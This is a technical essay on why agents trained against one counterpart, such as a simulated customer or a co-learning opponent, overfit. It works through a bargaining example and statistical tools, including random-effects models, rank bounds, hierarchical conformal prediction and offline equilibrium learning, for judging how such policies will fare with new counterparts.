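# Learning from a Single Counterpart: Why Interaction Policies Overfit, and What Would Justify Trusting Them with Others

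## The problem: one counterpart in training, many in use

Programs that negotiate, sell, play games or work alongside people usually learn from practice or from records of earlier interactions. Often all of those interactions were with one counterpart, such as a single simulated customer or a partner that was learning at the same time. In use, the program meets counterparts with different habits. How well it does then depends on how much of what it learned applies to counterparts generally rather than only to the one it trained with.

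A *policy* is the rule, now usually a trained model, that maps what an agent has seen so far to its next action. The *counterpart* is the other party in the interaction, human or machine, whether opponent, partner, customer or user. An *encounter* is one complete interaction, such as a negotiation from the opening offer to the deal or breakdown, and consists of turns. A *history* records who did what in one or more encounters. The *counterpart population* is the set of counterparts the policy may meet in use, together with how often each occurs. Formally, a counterpart is also a policy. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe the other agent by the probability that it takes each action after a given history, which covers both a chess program and a shopper.

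A small bargaining game has all of these parts. Two parties have ten units to split. The policy demands a number of units, the counterpart accepts or refuses, and the encounter ends. If the counterpart accepts, the policy gets what it demanded and the counterpart gets the rest. If it refuses, both get nothing. Each counterpart has a threshold and accepts any demand up to that number. The training counterpart's threshold is 8, so it will accept two units for itself but not one. In the population, the thresholds are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, equally often, and the policy cannot see which counterpart it is facing. The training counterpart is therefore an ordinary member of the population, though more lenient than average.

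Imitation and reinforcement learning turn a history into a policy in different ways. The simplest form of imitation, *behaviour cloning*, trains the policy to take the action that the recorded agent took in each recorded situation. It doesn't use rewards, so a policy that imitates a bargainer who always demanded 6 will demand 6, even if the counterpart would have accepted 8. Reinforcement learning does use rewards, and makes actions that led to a higher total reward (the *return*) more likely. It aims to maximise the expected return, which is an average over everything that can happen when the policy interacts with its environment. With one training counterpart, that counterpart is part of the environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this approach independent learning, because each agent treats all the others as part of its environment and runs an ordinary single-agent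 algorithm. Such an algorithm cannot distinguish a rule of the game (refusal earns nothing) from a habit of the counterpart (a threshold of 8).

### Three situations with one counterpart

"Training on one counterpart" covers situations that differ a good deal in what the learner can find out.

In the most limited of these cases, the learner has a logged history and no further access. Learning from rewards under this restriction is called offline reinforcement learning. As Murphy explains, the learner cannot know the consequences of actions that nobody took, and cannot try them. If the bargaining log contains only demands of 4 and 6, all accepted, thresholds of 6 and 9 fit it equally well, since the log contains no reply to a higher demand. More data of the same kind may not help. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) pointed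 out that collections of recorded dialogues were far too small to explore the possible strategies for spoken dialogue systems, and that a fixed collection of any size might not contain the best one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a practical check. If an elaborate offline method cannot beat behaviour cloning, the data may not hold enough information for reliable improvement, though the method may also be overfitting its own estimates.

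The learner's position looks much better when it has unlimited practice against one frozen counterpart. A frozen counterpart may still react to what happens within an encounter, but the rule by which it reacts never changes. In the bargaining game, a handful of trials is enough for the learner to try each demand, see 8 succeed and 9 fail, and have nothing more to discover about this counterpart. But it knows no more about the other members of the population than it did before, and a million further encounters would not change that, because it would still have sampled only one member.

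How well a policy does with others then depends heavily on which counterpart it trained against. *TextCraft* (2026) reports a test of this in a strategy game for language models. A model called Luna played against a bot, distilled the lessons into a handbook, and then used the handbook in 80 games against a panel of eight language models. After six generations of training, Luna won 63 of the 80 games if its training bot had played defensively, 44 if the bot had favoured early rushes, 23 if it had concentrated on its economy and 19 if it had moved at random. Training on all four bots together gave 50 wins. With only one handbook per condition, the difference between 63 and 50 is weak evidence that the right single bot is better than a mixture, but the spread from 19 to 63 is harder to attribute to chance.

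The counterpart may also adapt. In the bargaining game, a counterpart that repeatedly gets two units might lower its threshold to 7, and later to 6, so the learner would meet several thresholds without changing partners. Because each change is a response to the learner's own policy, this variety can be mistaken for practice with a population. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two agents trained against each other in a competitive game. After 8,000 episodes, the learner won 73.5% of its games against an outside opponent that moved at random, but by episode 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training rival stayed near 50% throughout, since the two were specialising against each other at the same pace, so the decline was not visible in the training games.

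Adaptation does not always end this way. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a negotiation together. The two resulting policies reached agreement in 94.8% and 92.9% of encounters with GLM-5.2, a language model that had taken no part in training, compared with 88.4% for the best policy of the same size trained against a frozen counterpart. But the method also used earlier versions of each side as opponents, so the policies faced more variety in training than a single adapting counterpart would have provided.

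### Two aims

Whether specialising is a mistake depends on whom the policy will meet next. Suppose it will meet the same counterpart with the same threshold, as when a firm negotiates every year with one supplier whose habits are stable. Then the right policy is the *best response*, the one that earns the most against that counterpart. In the example, it demands 8. Demanding 5 out of caution would give up three units a year for no benefit.

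This has a long history. Early chess programs assumed a faultless opponent, but, as Albrecht and Stone recount, researchers recognised that real players have limitations and that a program that knew them could do better than one preparing for the worst. The same holds for cooperation. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) advise an agent whose teammate plays a fixed strategy to learn that strategy and play the best response to it. They add that the problem becomes intricate once the teammate adapts. This limit applies to the yearly negotiation too, because a supplier that has changed its habits since last year is, for the policy, a different counterpart.

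The other aim is to do well on average across the population of counterparts the policy has never met, weighted by how often each turns up. A company that trains a sales agent on one simulated customer and then releases it to the public has this aim, even though it trained the agent for the first one. The best action can depend on which aim is chosen, as it does in the bargaining game.

### The generalisation gap

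Wang and colleagues put the difference into symbols. Write J_train(π) for the average return of policy π with its training counterpart, and J_deploy(π) for its average return when the counterpart comes from the population. The *generalisation gap* is the one minus the other:

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

"Learning from a Single Counterpart" calls this problem the static-counterpart mismatch. In the bargaining game, a demand of 8 always succeeds in training and earns 8. In use, only the two in five counterparts with thresholds of 8 or 9 accept it, so it earns 2/5 × 8 = 3.2 on average, 4.8 less than in training. A demand of 5 earns 5 with every counterpart.

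| Demand | Return in training | Share of population that accepts | Average return in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 in 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 in 5 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 in 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 in 5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 in 5 | 1.8 | −1.8 |

Four demands succeed in training, and their ranking in use is the exact reverse of their ranking in training. Reinforcement learning with the training counterpart will settle on 8, the worst of the four for the population.

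The gap measures how far the score in training overstates the score in use, so a small gap does not by itself make a policy good. A demand of 4 also has a gap of zero but earns less than a demand of 5 with every counterpart, and a demand of 9 has a negative gap and is even worse. Choosing between policies for general use requires J_deploy.

Training accounts for only part of the gap, because no policy could get 8 from a counterpart whose threshold is 5. Even a policy that knew every threshold in advance would average only 7, and the best single demand earns 5 in this population. Of the 4.8 units, 3 are the difference between the training score and what the best single demand earns, and the remaining 1.8 are lost by demanding 8 instead of making that best demand.

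The size of the gap also depends on which counterparts are in the population. Wang and colleagues trained policies against a frozen counterpart, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of these policies reached agreement with DeepSeek in 86.4% of encounters. It reached agreement in 88.4% of encounters with GLM-5.2, which it had never met, but in only 46.2% with a copy of itself. The policy therefore shows no gap when tested with GLM-5.2 and a gap of about 40 points when tested with its copy. These figures are agreement rates, but the same point applies to returns.

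Wang and colleagues also express the gap as the covariance between an encounter's return and how unlikely that encounter is with other counterparts. Roughly, the gap is positive when the encounters with high returns in training would be rare with others. The formula holds only if the training counterpart at least occasionally gives each reply that the others might give. The bargaining game violates this condition because the training counterpart never refuses a demand of 8. Every training encounter is the same, so the covariance is zero, but the gap is still 4.8.

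A negotiation experiment with real people gave much the same result as the toy example. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, which added up to 10, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a model to imitate the people, then trained it further by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitating model. Against that copy, the further-trained model averaged 7.1 points, compared with 5.4 for the imitating model. With people, it averaged 4.3, less than the imitating model's 4.7.

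The loss came from deals that fell through. When the improved model reached a deal with a person, it scored slightly higher than the imitating model, 6.4 against 6.2, but it reached one in only 67.3% of encounters, against 76.5%. Lewis and colleagues observed that their reward-trained models tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. Pursuing reward could still work with people. A variant that kept the imitating model but simulated possible continuations of the conversation before each message scored 5.2 with them.

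### Where the question arose

Three lines of research reached the problem from different directions. The oldest is opponent modelling, which means predicting another agent from its past behaviour. Albrecht and Stone trace it to the beginnings of game theory and to "fictitious play" (1951), in which each player assumes that the other will keep choosing actions with the frequencies seen so far. Many early methods treated the other agent's behaviour as fixed, which made the modelling easier. The work was mostly about the first aim, doing well against the agent already observed.

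Work on dialogue systems drew attention to the second aim. Recorded conversations were too few to learn from directly, so researchers in the early 2000s trained their systems on *user simulators*, programs that play the human user. The standard practice was to test each system on the same simulator that had trained it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues instead built three simulators from the same flight-booking dialogues and tested each learned policy on all three. The policy trained with the crudest simulator scored 129.9 on that simulator, well above the best hand-written system's 108.2, but only 62.9 on the most elaborate one. Policies trained with the better simulators kept their scores when tested on the crudest one.

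In research on cooperation, *ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of building an agent that can join teammates it has never met. Stone and colleagues set it as a challenge to the field in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the problem's assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change its teammates' policies, and all of them share a common objective. The survey also notes that training together often gives a team good results but leaves its members performing poorly with strangers. The test that Stone and colleagues proposed in effect estimates J_deploy. It draws a competent team at random from a pool, replaces one member with the candidate, records the score, and repeats. A developer with a single counterpart has no such pool.

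## What one counterpart can reveal about a population

Interaction data are sampled at three levels: counterparts from a population, encounters with each counterpart, and turns within each encounter. A log of 1,000 negotiations with one supplier, ten turns each, contains 10,000 turns but only one counterpart. The 1,000 encounters help predict how that supplier will negotiate next time, but for predicting how a different supplier will negotiate, the sample size is one, or not much more.

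### How much a thousand encounters are worth

Take a policy that no longer changes, and write R_ij for its return in encounter j with counterpart i. A standard statistical model, the random-effects model, splits this return into three parts:

R_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

Here μ is the policy's average return over the population, which is J_deploy. The term u_i is how far its long-run average return with counterpart i is above or below μ, and e_ij is the chance variation in a particular encounter. Both u_i and e_ij average zero, with variances σ_u² and σ_e². If counterpart 1 is the training counterpart, J_train is μ + u_1, so the generalisation gap is u_1. For a demand of 8 in the bargaining game, μ is 3.2 and u_1 is 4.8.

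Suppose that a developer draws K counterparts at random, runs m encounters with each and averages all the returns. As an estimate of μ, this average has the variance

σ_u²/K + σ_e²/(Km)

More encounters with the same counterparts shrink only the second term. Modeling single turns would add a third term, which shrinks as the total number of turns grows, but it would not change the first.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_e²), is the share of the variance in returns that lies between counterparts. It is also the correlation between two encounters with the same counterpart. Dividing the total variance, σ_u² + σ_e², by the variance of the average gives the *effective sample size*, the number of encounters that would estimate μ equally well if each were with a newly drawn counterpart:

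Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With one counterpart, a thousand encounters and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 1000/300.7, or about 3.3. A million more encounters would add almost nothing, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ for one counterpart.

| ρ | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
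| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bargaining game belongs in the bottom row. Each counterpart's threshold stays the same across encounters, so for any demand from 6 to 9, all the variance is between counterparts. At any of these demands, a thousand encounters with one counterpart provide no more information about the population than a single encounter. Everyone accepts a demand of 5, so it produces no variance. ρ therefore depends on the policy as well as the population, and a cautious policy can make differences between counterparts matter less.

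### The variance that one counterpart cannot show

A developer with one counterpart does not know which row of the table applies. Estimating σ_u² requires comparing the averages of different counterparts, and the usual formula for a sample variance divides by K − 1, which is zero when K is 1. Without further assumptions, no other formula can estimate σ_u² from one counterpart either. A long log with one counterpart gives a precise estimate of the sum μ + u_1, but it cannot separate μ from u_1. In the bargaining game, the sum for a demand of 8 is 8. The log would be identical if everyone in the population had a threshold of 8, but only the population with five different thresholds produces a gap.

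One counterpart can still disprove a claim about all of them. The training counterpart refused 9 and accepted 8, so not every counterpart accepts 9, and at least one accepts 8. Its responses don't show how many others would do the same.

Psychologists made the same error with words instead of counterparts when they analysed experiments on language, as Clark (1973) argued in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and are faster with the nouns. A test that allows only for differences between readers can support a conclusion about how new readers would do with the same 40 words. It can't support one about nouns and verbs in general, since the 20 nouns may just happen to be easy. Recruiting more readers wouldn't help, because they would all read the same words.

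Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests allowing for only one of the two sources of variation could, in extreme cases, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) judged that Clark's critique had profoundly changed the analysis of language and memory experiments, but that misconceptions about it were common.

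Training on one counterpart is like running the experiment with one word. Suppose again that ρ = 0.3 and there are a thousand encounters, with normally distributed returns. An ordinary 95% confidence interval that treats the encounters as independent draws from the population will contain this counterpart's own long-run average 95% of the time, but μ only about 8% of the time. Clark's remedy was to include the variation between words in the test. That works with 20 nouns, but data from one counterpart contain no variation between counterparts to include.

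### The rank argument

Even without a model of the returns, we can calculate the exact probability that the policy will earn less with the next counterpart than with the one already observed.

A counterpart's score is the policy's average return over a fixed number of encounters with it. Counterparts are *exchangeable* if any ordering of the same scores is equally probable, as it is for random draws from one population. If the counterparts are exchangeable and one has been observed, the next will score lower with probability one half. If K have been observed, each of the K + 1 counterparts is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the next one has it with probability 1/(K + 1). Ties can only reduce these probabilities.

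A developer can therefore use the lowest of K counterparts' scores as a lower bound for the next counterpart's score, and the bound will fail with probability at most 1/(K + 1). A 95% bound of this kind needs at least 19 counterparts, and a 99% bound needs at least 99. With a single counterpart, the bound has 50% confidence, however many encounters went into the score.

These probabilities are averages over the random draw of both the observed counterparts and the next one. If a developer chooses a demand of 8 in the bargaining game before meeting any counterpart, the result with the next counterpart will be worse than with the first in 24% of cases, better in 24% and the same in 52%. But once the first counterpart has accepted the demand, the next result can only be the same or worse, and the next counterpart will still refuse with probability 60%.

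Exchangeability is also easy to lose. Developers rarely draw a counterpart at random. They use the language model they have access to, or the supplier that agreed to share its records. Training on the counterpart also breaks exchangeability, because the policy has then adapted to that counterpart and not to the next. Suppose there are five equally common counterparts, each of which accepts only one demand, and no two accept the same one. A policy trained on any one of them would do worse with the next counterpart 80% of the time, well over one half. The 19 counterparts must therefore be held out from training, and a developer who has trained on the only counterpart available has no held-out counterparts.

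### Conformal prediction for a new group

*Conformal prediction* extends the ranking idea from single bounds to sets of predicted values. If the observations are exchangeable, the set contains the next observation with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever the distribution of the data. Encounters pooled from several counterparts are usually not exchangeable, because two encounters with the same counterpart tend to be more alike than two with different counterparts.

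Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied data with this structure, such as repeated measurements on each of several patients. They distinguished predicting another observation on a known subject from predicting one on a new subject. These tasks correspond to the two aims a policy can have. The known subject's own data are enough for the first task. By the rank argument, 19 encounters with one supplier give a 95% lower bound for the twentieth.

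A simple valid way to build a prediction interval for a new subject is to pick one observation at random from each known subject and rank those observations. A two-sided 95% interval then needs at least 39 subjects. To waste less data, Dunn and colleagues also repeated the random draw many times and averaged the results. Averaging required essentially the same number of subjects, and the proven coverage fell to 90%, although in practice it stayed close to 95%.

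Another of their methods does return an interval from a single subject. It averages the subjects' observed distributions and takes the middle 95%. But its guarantee holds only as the number of subjects grows without limit, so a narrow interval does not necessarily mean there was enough data to justify one. Given a thousand accepted demands of 8 from the training counterpart in the bargaining game, the method would return an interval from 8 to 8, and 60% of the population would fall outside it.

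Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, proposed a method that uses every observation. Their example is predicting the test score of a child in a classroom that was not part of the study. They call the method hierarchical conformal prediction, and it has three steps:

1. Split the known groups into two sets. Fit a prediction model on the first set and keep the second, of K₁ groups, for calibration.
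2. Compute the model's error on every observation in the calibration groups. Give each group a total weight of 1/(K₁ + 1), shared equally among its observations, and place the remaining 1/(K₁ + 1) at infinity to stand for the new group.
3. Find the error size that covers 95% of the total weight. The prediction set contains every value within that distance of the model's prediction.

If the weight at infinity exceeds 5%, the error size in the last step is infinite and the set contains every possible value. Avoiding this takes 19 calibration groups, the same number as before. With one calibration counterpart and a thousand encounters, each encounter has a weight of 1/2000 and the other half of the total weight is at infinity. Another thousand encounters with that counterpart would halve the weight of each encounter but would not change the weight at infinity.

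Nineteen groups are barely enough, because the method must then use the largest error in the calibration data. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method is conservative when there are few groups, and extends it to address a related limitation. The original method predicts the first observation from a new group, so it cannot use any early observations from that group. A firm that has negotiated four times with a new supplier would have to ignore those negotiations.

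The new group is incomplete while the reference groups are complete, so they are not exchangeable. To address this, Mallick and colleagues pick a reference group at random, assign its size to the new group and remove it from the calibration data. They then use about half of the early observations to adapt the prediction model to the new group, and the rest for calibration. The method still guarantees at least 95% coverage.

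Early observations complement the reference groups, but on their own they can be used to answer only a narrower question. When no reference group is large enough to use, the method falls back on the new group's own data. A finite 95% set then requires 37 early observations, so it isn't available until the counterpart is already familiar.

### Learning from a sample of tasks

The results so far concern a policy or prediction model that has already been chosen. Choosing one that will suit new counterparts is harder. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed a general version of this problem, in which a learner receives n tasks, drawn at random from an environment of related tasks, and m examples of each. The learner must use these to select a *hypothesis space*, a set of candidate solutions, that will contain a good solution to tasks it has not yet seen. In one experiment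 that Baxter describes, a similarity measure learnt from 400 Japanese characters was used to learn 2,600 others. If counterparts are the tasks and encounters are the examples, the learner can carry the hypothesis space over from one counterpart to the next.

Baxter proved that the average error on the training tasks is a reliable guide to the average error on new ones if both n and m are large enough. For losses between 0 and 1, an accuracy of ε and a failure probability of δ, the required number of tasks is at least

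(256/ε²) · log(8C/δ)

where C measures the richness of the family of hypothesis spaces and is never less than 1. The number of examples per task, m, does not appear in this condition, so no quantity of encounters makes up for a shortage of counterparts. There is help in the other direction. When the learner is choosing features for a neural network, the examples needed per task grow as a + b/n, where a is the number needed if the right features are already known and b measures the complexity of the possible features. With more tasks, each one needs fewer examples.

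The constants are too large to be useful in practice. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 130,000 tasks even when C is 1. Baxter shows that this many tasks are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. The number is so much larger than 19 partly because the bound holds for every hypothesis space in the family at once, including whichever one the learner chooses. Baxter's model also assumes independent labelled examples, which suits a learner that predicts whether a counterpart will accept a given demand better than one whose own demands influence what it sees next.

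Even where the guarantee applies, a good hypothesis space only contains a good solution for the new counterpart, and the learner needs some encounters with that counterpart to find it. The guarantee also covers only the average error across counterparts. If the best solutions have an average error of 0.1, up to a fifth of the counterparts could still have an error of 0.5 or more. According to Baxter, what a learner learns from a single task is "likely to be specific to that task".

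### Can assumptions replace the missing counterparts?

The main reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A developer may have good reason to believe that counterparts differ little, and a Bayesian analysis can include that belief as a *prior*, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data.

Suppose that, from experience with other markets, a developer expects a policy's population average μ to be about 5, with a standard deviation of 1. A long series of encounters with one counterpart then averages 8. If the developer assumes that counterparts vary with a standard deviation of 2, the updated estimate of μ is 5.6. If the developer assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate is 7.4. The data cannot show which assumption is right because they come from one counterpart. Experience with other markets supports the assumption if it included several counterparts in each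 market, but then the support comes from having sampled several counterparts.

If the u_i follow a normal distribution, the long-run average with one counterpart is a single observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and unknown variance. Valid confidence intervals for μ can be built from such an observation, although textbooks teach that they can't. In *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, Portnoy (2019) recalls Charles Stein presenting the puzzle to a class in 1965, and Wall, Boen and Tweedie took it up again in 2001. In the version Gerard (2026) analyses in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, the statistician fixes a guess A before seeing the observation X. The 95% interval then runs from A − 9.15(X − A) to A + 10.15(X − A), with the ends swapped if X is below A.

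The interval works because it fails only when X is much closer to A than μ is. If the variance is small, X falls near μ, so the distance from A to X is a fair estimate of the distance from A to μ. If the variance is large, X could fall almost anywhere and seldom lands very close to A. Multiplying the distance from A to X by about ten covers the cases in between.

In the bargaining game, such an interval would be useless. With a guess of 5 and an observed average of 6, it runs from −4.15 to 15.15, although returns can only lie between 0 and 10. It would be narrower than the range of possible returns only if the guess were within about half a unit of the observation. Portnoy derived the interval with the smallest worst-case expected length, and at 95% Gerard's is almost identical, so better mathematics will not shrink it much. As *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian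 means with unknown variance* (2023) notes, intervals of this kind also contain the guess whatever the observation is, so one counterpart can never show that the guess was wrong.

Gerard's example shows how much depends on the guess. Astronomers have confirmed three objects from other star systems passing through the Solar System. Before they found the first, a forecast had put the average speed of such objects, measured far from the Sun, at 25 km/s. The first object's speed was 26.4 km/s. With 25 as the guess, the interval for the average runs from 12.2 to 39.2, but with 20 it would have run from about −39 to 85. The third object's speed was 58 km/s, which does not contradict the first interval because that interval is only for the average. A policy, however, has to deal with the next counterpart, not the average.

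With the same approach, one counterpart does reveal something about σ_u. *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* (Rodríguez) shows that a single normal observation gives an upper limit for the standard deviation. At 95% confidence, the limit is 17 times the distance between the observation and the guess. A lower limit above zero requires an assumption about how many standard deviations the guess can be from the mean. In the example above, the upper limit for σ_u would be 17 units, which adds no information because a quantity confined between 0 and 10 cannot have a standard deviation above 5.

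These intervals also assume a normal distribution, which fits the bargaining game poorly because a demand of 8 earns either 8 or nothing. Rodríguez gives a version that requires only a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but the game's two separate outcomes do not meet those conditions either. At 95% confidence, this version's interval extends 19 times the distance between the observation and the guess in each direction.

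Assumptions about the counterparts themselves can support much stronger conclusions. If the developer knows, perhaps from a rule that binds every buyer, that no threshold is below 5, then a demand of 5 will succeed with everyone. This conclusion doesn't depend on a normal distribution, a random draw, or the thousand encounters.

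## What the history of an encounter leaves out

A history is an incomplete record even of one counterpart, because it contains replies only to the actions that someone took. If a firm in the bargaining game has always demanded 6 from the same supplier, and the supplier has always accepted, the log doesn't show whether the supplier would have accepted a demand for 7.

The firm could close this gap in a single encounter by demanding 7, but it could not fix a shortage of counterparts that way. A developer who has only the log cannot test that demand, however, and the firm may see no reason to try it.

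### Beliefs that play never tests

A firm that believes the threshold is 6 will demand 6, and the supplier will accept, as the firm expected. If the threshold is really 8, the firm gives up two units in every encounter and never sees a sign of its mistake. Fudenberg and Levine named such situations in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could actually gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The firm and the supplier are not in a Nash equilibrium, because the firm would gain by demanding 8.

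Levine and Fudenberg also gave conditions on beliefs under which a self-confirming equilibrium was supposed to have the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample, so those conditions are not enough to make untested beliefs harmless.

Mistakes in the other direction tend to correct themselves. A firm that believed the threshold was 9 would demand 9, get nothing, and learn that it was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, make the same point about governments, which get evidence against a false belief when it leads them to try a bad policy, but not when it keeps them from trying a good one. A learner that relies on its own experience will therefore lose its overconfident beliefs sooner than its overcautious ones.

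Even if the data include some deviations, they may not be enough to predict what a different policy would do. In one example, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Now and then one country refuses, the investor puts everything into the other, and the refusing country gets nothing. The records contain many such refusals, but never two at once. From these records, the agency estimates that granting monopolies yields 3.3 units of welfare per country on average and refusing yields zero. But if both countries refused, the investor would have nowhere better to go, and each country would get 4.

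According to Fudenberg and Levine, patient players will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from normal play, but false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away can persist however patient the players are. For example, a negotiator might test an unusual opening offer but never learn how the counterpart would answer an unusual second offer after that.

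A learner that knows what its counterpart wants can predict some replies without testing them. In 1999, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refined self-confirming equilibrium so that players use information about their opponents' payoffs to form beliefs about untested replies. This works only if the information is right. In the bargaining game, a learner that assumed the counterpart cared only about its own units would expect it to accept a demand of 9, since one unit is better than none, but the training counterpart refuses.

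### Two games that fit the same data

The missing replies matter more for a policy that will meet other counterparts. In *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a table-tennis player who prepares for an unfamiliar opponent by watching the opponent's earlier matches. The best response to that earlier play may fail if the opponent changes strategy, so the player might prefer an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average return against any opponent. A developer who could compute such a strategy from a log would not need to know the counterpart population.

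*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows that a log may not be enough to identify the equilibrium, even if it contains unlimited examples of equilibrium play. The proof uses two small games. In both, the row player chooses a1 or a2 and wants a high payoff, while the column player chooses b1 or b2 and wants a low one.

| | Game 1, b1 | Game 1, b2 | Game 2, b1 | Game 2, b2 |
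|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The games differ only in the payoff for a2 against b1, the only combination missing from the log. In Game 1, the column player always does better with b1, and the row player's best reply to b1 is a1, so the equilibrium is a1 and b1, with a payoff of 0.25. In Game 2, the row player always does better with a2, and the column player's best reply to a2 is b2, so the equilibrium is a2 and b2, with a payoff of 0.75. The log includes both equilibria and fits both games perfectly.

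An algorithm that sees only the log must give the same answer for both games. Cui and Du measure an answer's distance from equilibrium as what the row player could earn with a best response to the proposed column strategy, minus what the proposed row strategy would earn against the column player's best response. This difference is zero only at an equilibrium. If the algorithm proposes a2 with probability p and b2 with probability q, the difference is at least 0.25(p + q) in Game 1 and at least 0.5 − 0.25(p + q) in Game 2. These bounds add up to 0.5, so the answer is at least 0.25 from equilibrium in at least one of the games, however long the log is. If both players choose each action half the time, the distance is exactly 0.25 in both games.

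A developer who needs a policy only for the row player faces half that loss. Playing a1 and a2 equally often guarantees 0.125 less than the equilibrium payoff in either game, and no other mixture does better in both. Cui and Du add that the same pair of games prevents learning when the players take turns, as in bargaining.

A log from one counterpart usually leaves out more. Suppose that the column player always chose b2. The log then contains payoffs of 0.5 for a1 and 0.75 for a2, and a2 is the best response to this counterpart in both games. Against a new counterpart that chooses b1, a2 earns 0 in Game 1 and 1 in Game 2, while a1 earns 0.25 in both. The row player cannot tell from the log which game it is playing. Reweighting the logged encounters to resemble those with the new counterpart would not help, because none of them include b1.

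### How much a log must cover

*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the situations and replies that matter for judging a policy. In Cui and Du's terms, a log covers a pair of strategies if every combination of situation and actions that the pair can produce has some chance of appearing in it. They compare two main conditions:

- *Single-strategy coverage*: the log covers the equilibrium pair.
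- *Unilateral coverage*: the log also covers every pair in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other does anything at all.

When an agent learns in an environment without other players, data covering one good policy is enough to learn a policy about as good. In a game, the learner also has to know that no player would gain by deviating. This requires unilateral coverage, meaning data on the equilibrium and on every case where one player deviates from it while the others don't. In a two-player payoff table with ten actions each and an equilibrium in a single cell, the data must cover the whole row and column through that cell, which is 19 of the 100 cells.

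Cui and Du's log has single-strategy coverage but lacks unilateral coverage, because the missing cell is in the required row or column in both games. Since no algorithm can succeed with this log, they conclude that no weaker coverage condition is sufficient for every game. They also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C*, the largest factor by which any required combination is rarer in the log than under the strategy pair that produces it. If C* is 100, the guarantee needs about 100 times as much data as it would if the frequencies matched.

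This condition is hard to check in advance because the data that can be left out depend on the solution. The log could omit a2 against b2 in Game 1 and a1 against b1 in Game 2. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the condition circular for this reason. The condition may also be impossible to meet in large games. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats full coverage of a policy and all deviations from it as infeasible in such games. Among the solutions that look good in the data, it instead favours those that the data support most firmly.

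Recording experts does not solve the problem. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) constructs a zero-sum game in which no algorithm can recover an equilibrium from recordings of equilibrium play, even infinitely many, unless it can also interact. This happens when an opponent could steer the game into situations the experts never reached with each other.

But many games are easier than the worst case. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) gives an algorithm that computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each strategy. It then chooses the strategies that minimize a player's largest possible gain from deviating, using the optimistic estimate for the deviation and the pessimistic one for the current strategy. The guarantee depends on how well the log covers the equilibrium and the deviation with the highest optimistic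 estimate. If the log covers that deviation poorly, the calculation can use a better-covered one instead, which adds the difference between their optimistic estimates to the error bound. The log needs only enough data on clearly bad deviations to rule them out.

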